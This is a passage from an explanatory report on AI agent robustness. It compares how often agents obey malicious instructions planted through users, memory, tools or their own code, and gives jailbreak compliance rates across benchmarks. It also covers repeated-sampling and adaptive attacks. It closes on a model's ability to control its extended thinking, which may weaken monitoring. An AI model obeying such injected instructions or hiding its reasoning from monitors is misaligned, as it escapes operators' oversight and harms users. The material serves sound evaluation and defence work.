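| The user | 2 to 16 points fewer for Kimi K2, 14 to 30 more for Qwen-Plus |
| The agent's stored memory | 8 points fewer for Claude Haiku, 6 to 26 more for Qwen-Plus, 5 to 14 more for DeepSeek |

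Each setting has 50 tasks per source, so one task changes a result by two percentage points and the smallest changes mean little. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the result on the agent's own code. If thinking made no difference and the 12 comparisons were independent, the probability that all 12 would show more failures with thinking would be about 1 in 4,000. The comparisons share tasks and models, so they are not fully independent, but the pattern is still striking.

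Zheng and colleagues suggest that agents treat their own code and tools as authoritative, and that reasoning leads them to justify following bad instructions from these sources. For other sources, they think the effect of reasoning depends on whether a model uses it to question an instruction or to find reasons to obey. This explanation fits the cases they describe, but they did not test it separately.

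Someone who can rewrite an agent's code already has a great deal of control over it, and an agent should normally follow its system instructions. Failures from this source are therefore less surprising than failures caused by a product description. But they show that an operator cannot rely on reasoning to protect an agent whose system has been compromised. A permission limit outside the agent would still work, unless the attacker could change it too.

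Adding the safety rules to the agents' instructions helped against malicious instructions from some sources. In food delivery, the average failure rate across all seven agents fell from 20.3% to 4.6% when the malicious instructions came from users, and from 11.1% to 4.4% when they were in outside content. But the agents still failed on 45.3% of tasks when the instructions came from a tool and on 43.4% when they came from the agents' own code, both of which the agents trusted.

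### When an adversary chooses the inputs

An average error rate describes how often a model fails on a particular mix of prompts. If *D*(*x*) is the share of prompts that are *x*, and *f*(*x*) is the probability that the model fails on *x*, the average is

$$\bar{f} = \sum_x D(x)\, f(x)$$

Ordinary users determine *D* without trying to cause failures. An attacker looks for a prompt with a high *f*(*x*) and can then send it every time. If a model always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the others, it fails on average once per million prompts drawn at random, but every time for an attacker who has found one of the failing prompts.

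Ri and colleagues' tests of four models show how much the results depend on the choice of prompts. AdvBench consists mainly of plain harmful requests, while the WildJailbreak and FORTRESS prompts in the study were written to get past a model's safeguards. The table gives the share of prompts that each model answered, with no change to the model between columns.

| Model | AdvBench | WildJailbreak | FORTRESS |
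|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.9% | 85.7% | 91.2% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 3.4% | 68.0% | 88.7% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 3.7% | 47.6% | 51.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.1% | 23.0% | 44.9% |

Olmo looks slightly safer than GPT-OSS on AdvBench alone, but it complied two to three times as often on prompts designed to defeat it. The prompt collections also cover different topics, which may explain some of the gap.

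An attacker can also send the same prompt repeatedly, since sampling may produce a different answer each time. Jiang and colleagues measured this by sampling five responses to each prompt in a small version of StrongREJECT. Kimi k1.5 gave a safe response 72.7% of the time, but all five responses were safe for only 41.7% of prompts. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 93.7% and 78.3%. The second figure for each model is the same calculation as pass^k, with safety in place of success, and it matters more here because the attacker needs only one unsafe response.

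Claude Opus 4.5's harmless response rate of 99.78% still leaves 0.22% of responses that were not harmless. If every attempt had an independent 0.22% chance of getting a harmful response, 1,000 attempts would have an 89% chance of producing at least one. The same average rate could also come from a few prompts on which the model nearly always fails, and an attacker who found one of them would need few attempts.

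Attackers can also adapt to a defence. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI tested o1 with attacks essentially designed for models without deliberative alignment, and he expected people to develop new ones aimed at its reasoning. OpenAI's results therefore showed that reasoning helped against existing attacks, but not how well it would hold up once attackers had studied it. Later models have improved in some respects. Mythos 5.1 is Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of malicious instructions hidden in content that an agent reads, although a benchmark can only include attacks that somebody has already thought of.

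If an attack succeeds, an operator might still notice it by reading the agent's reasoning. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling the content of its extended thinking, and considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.
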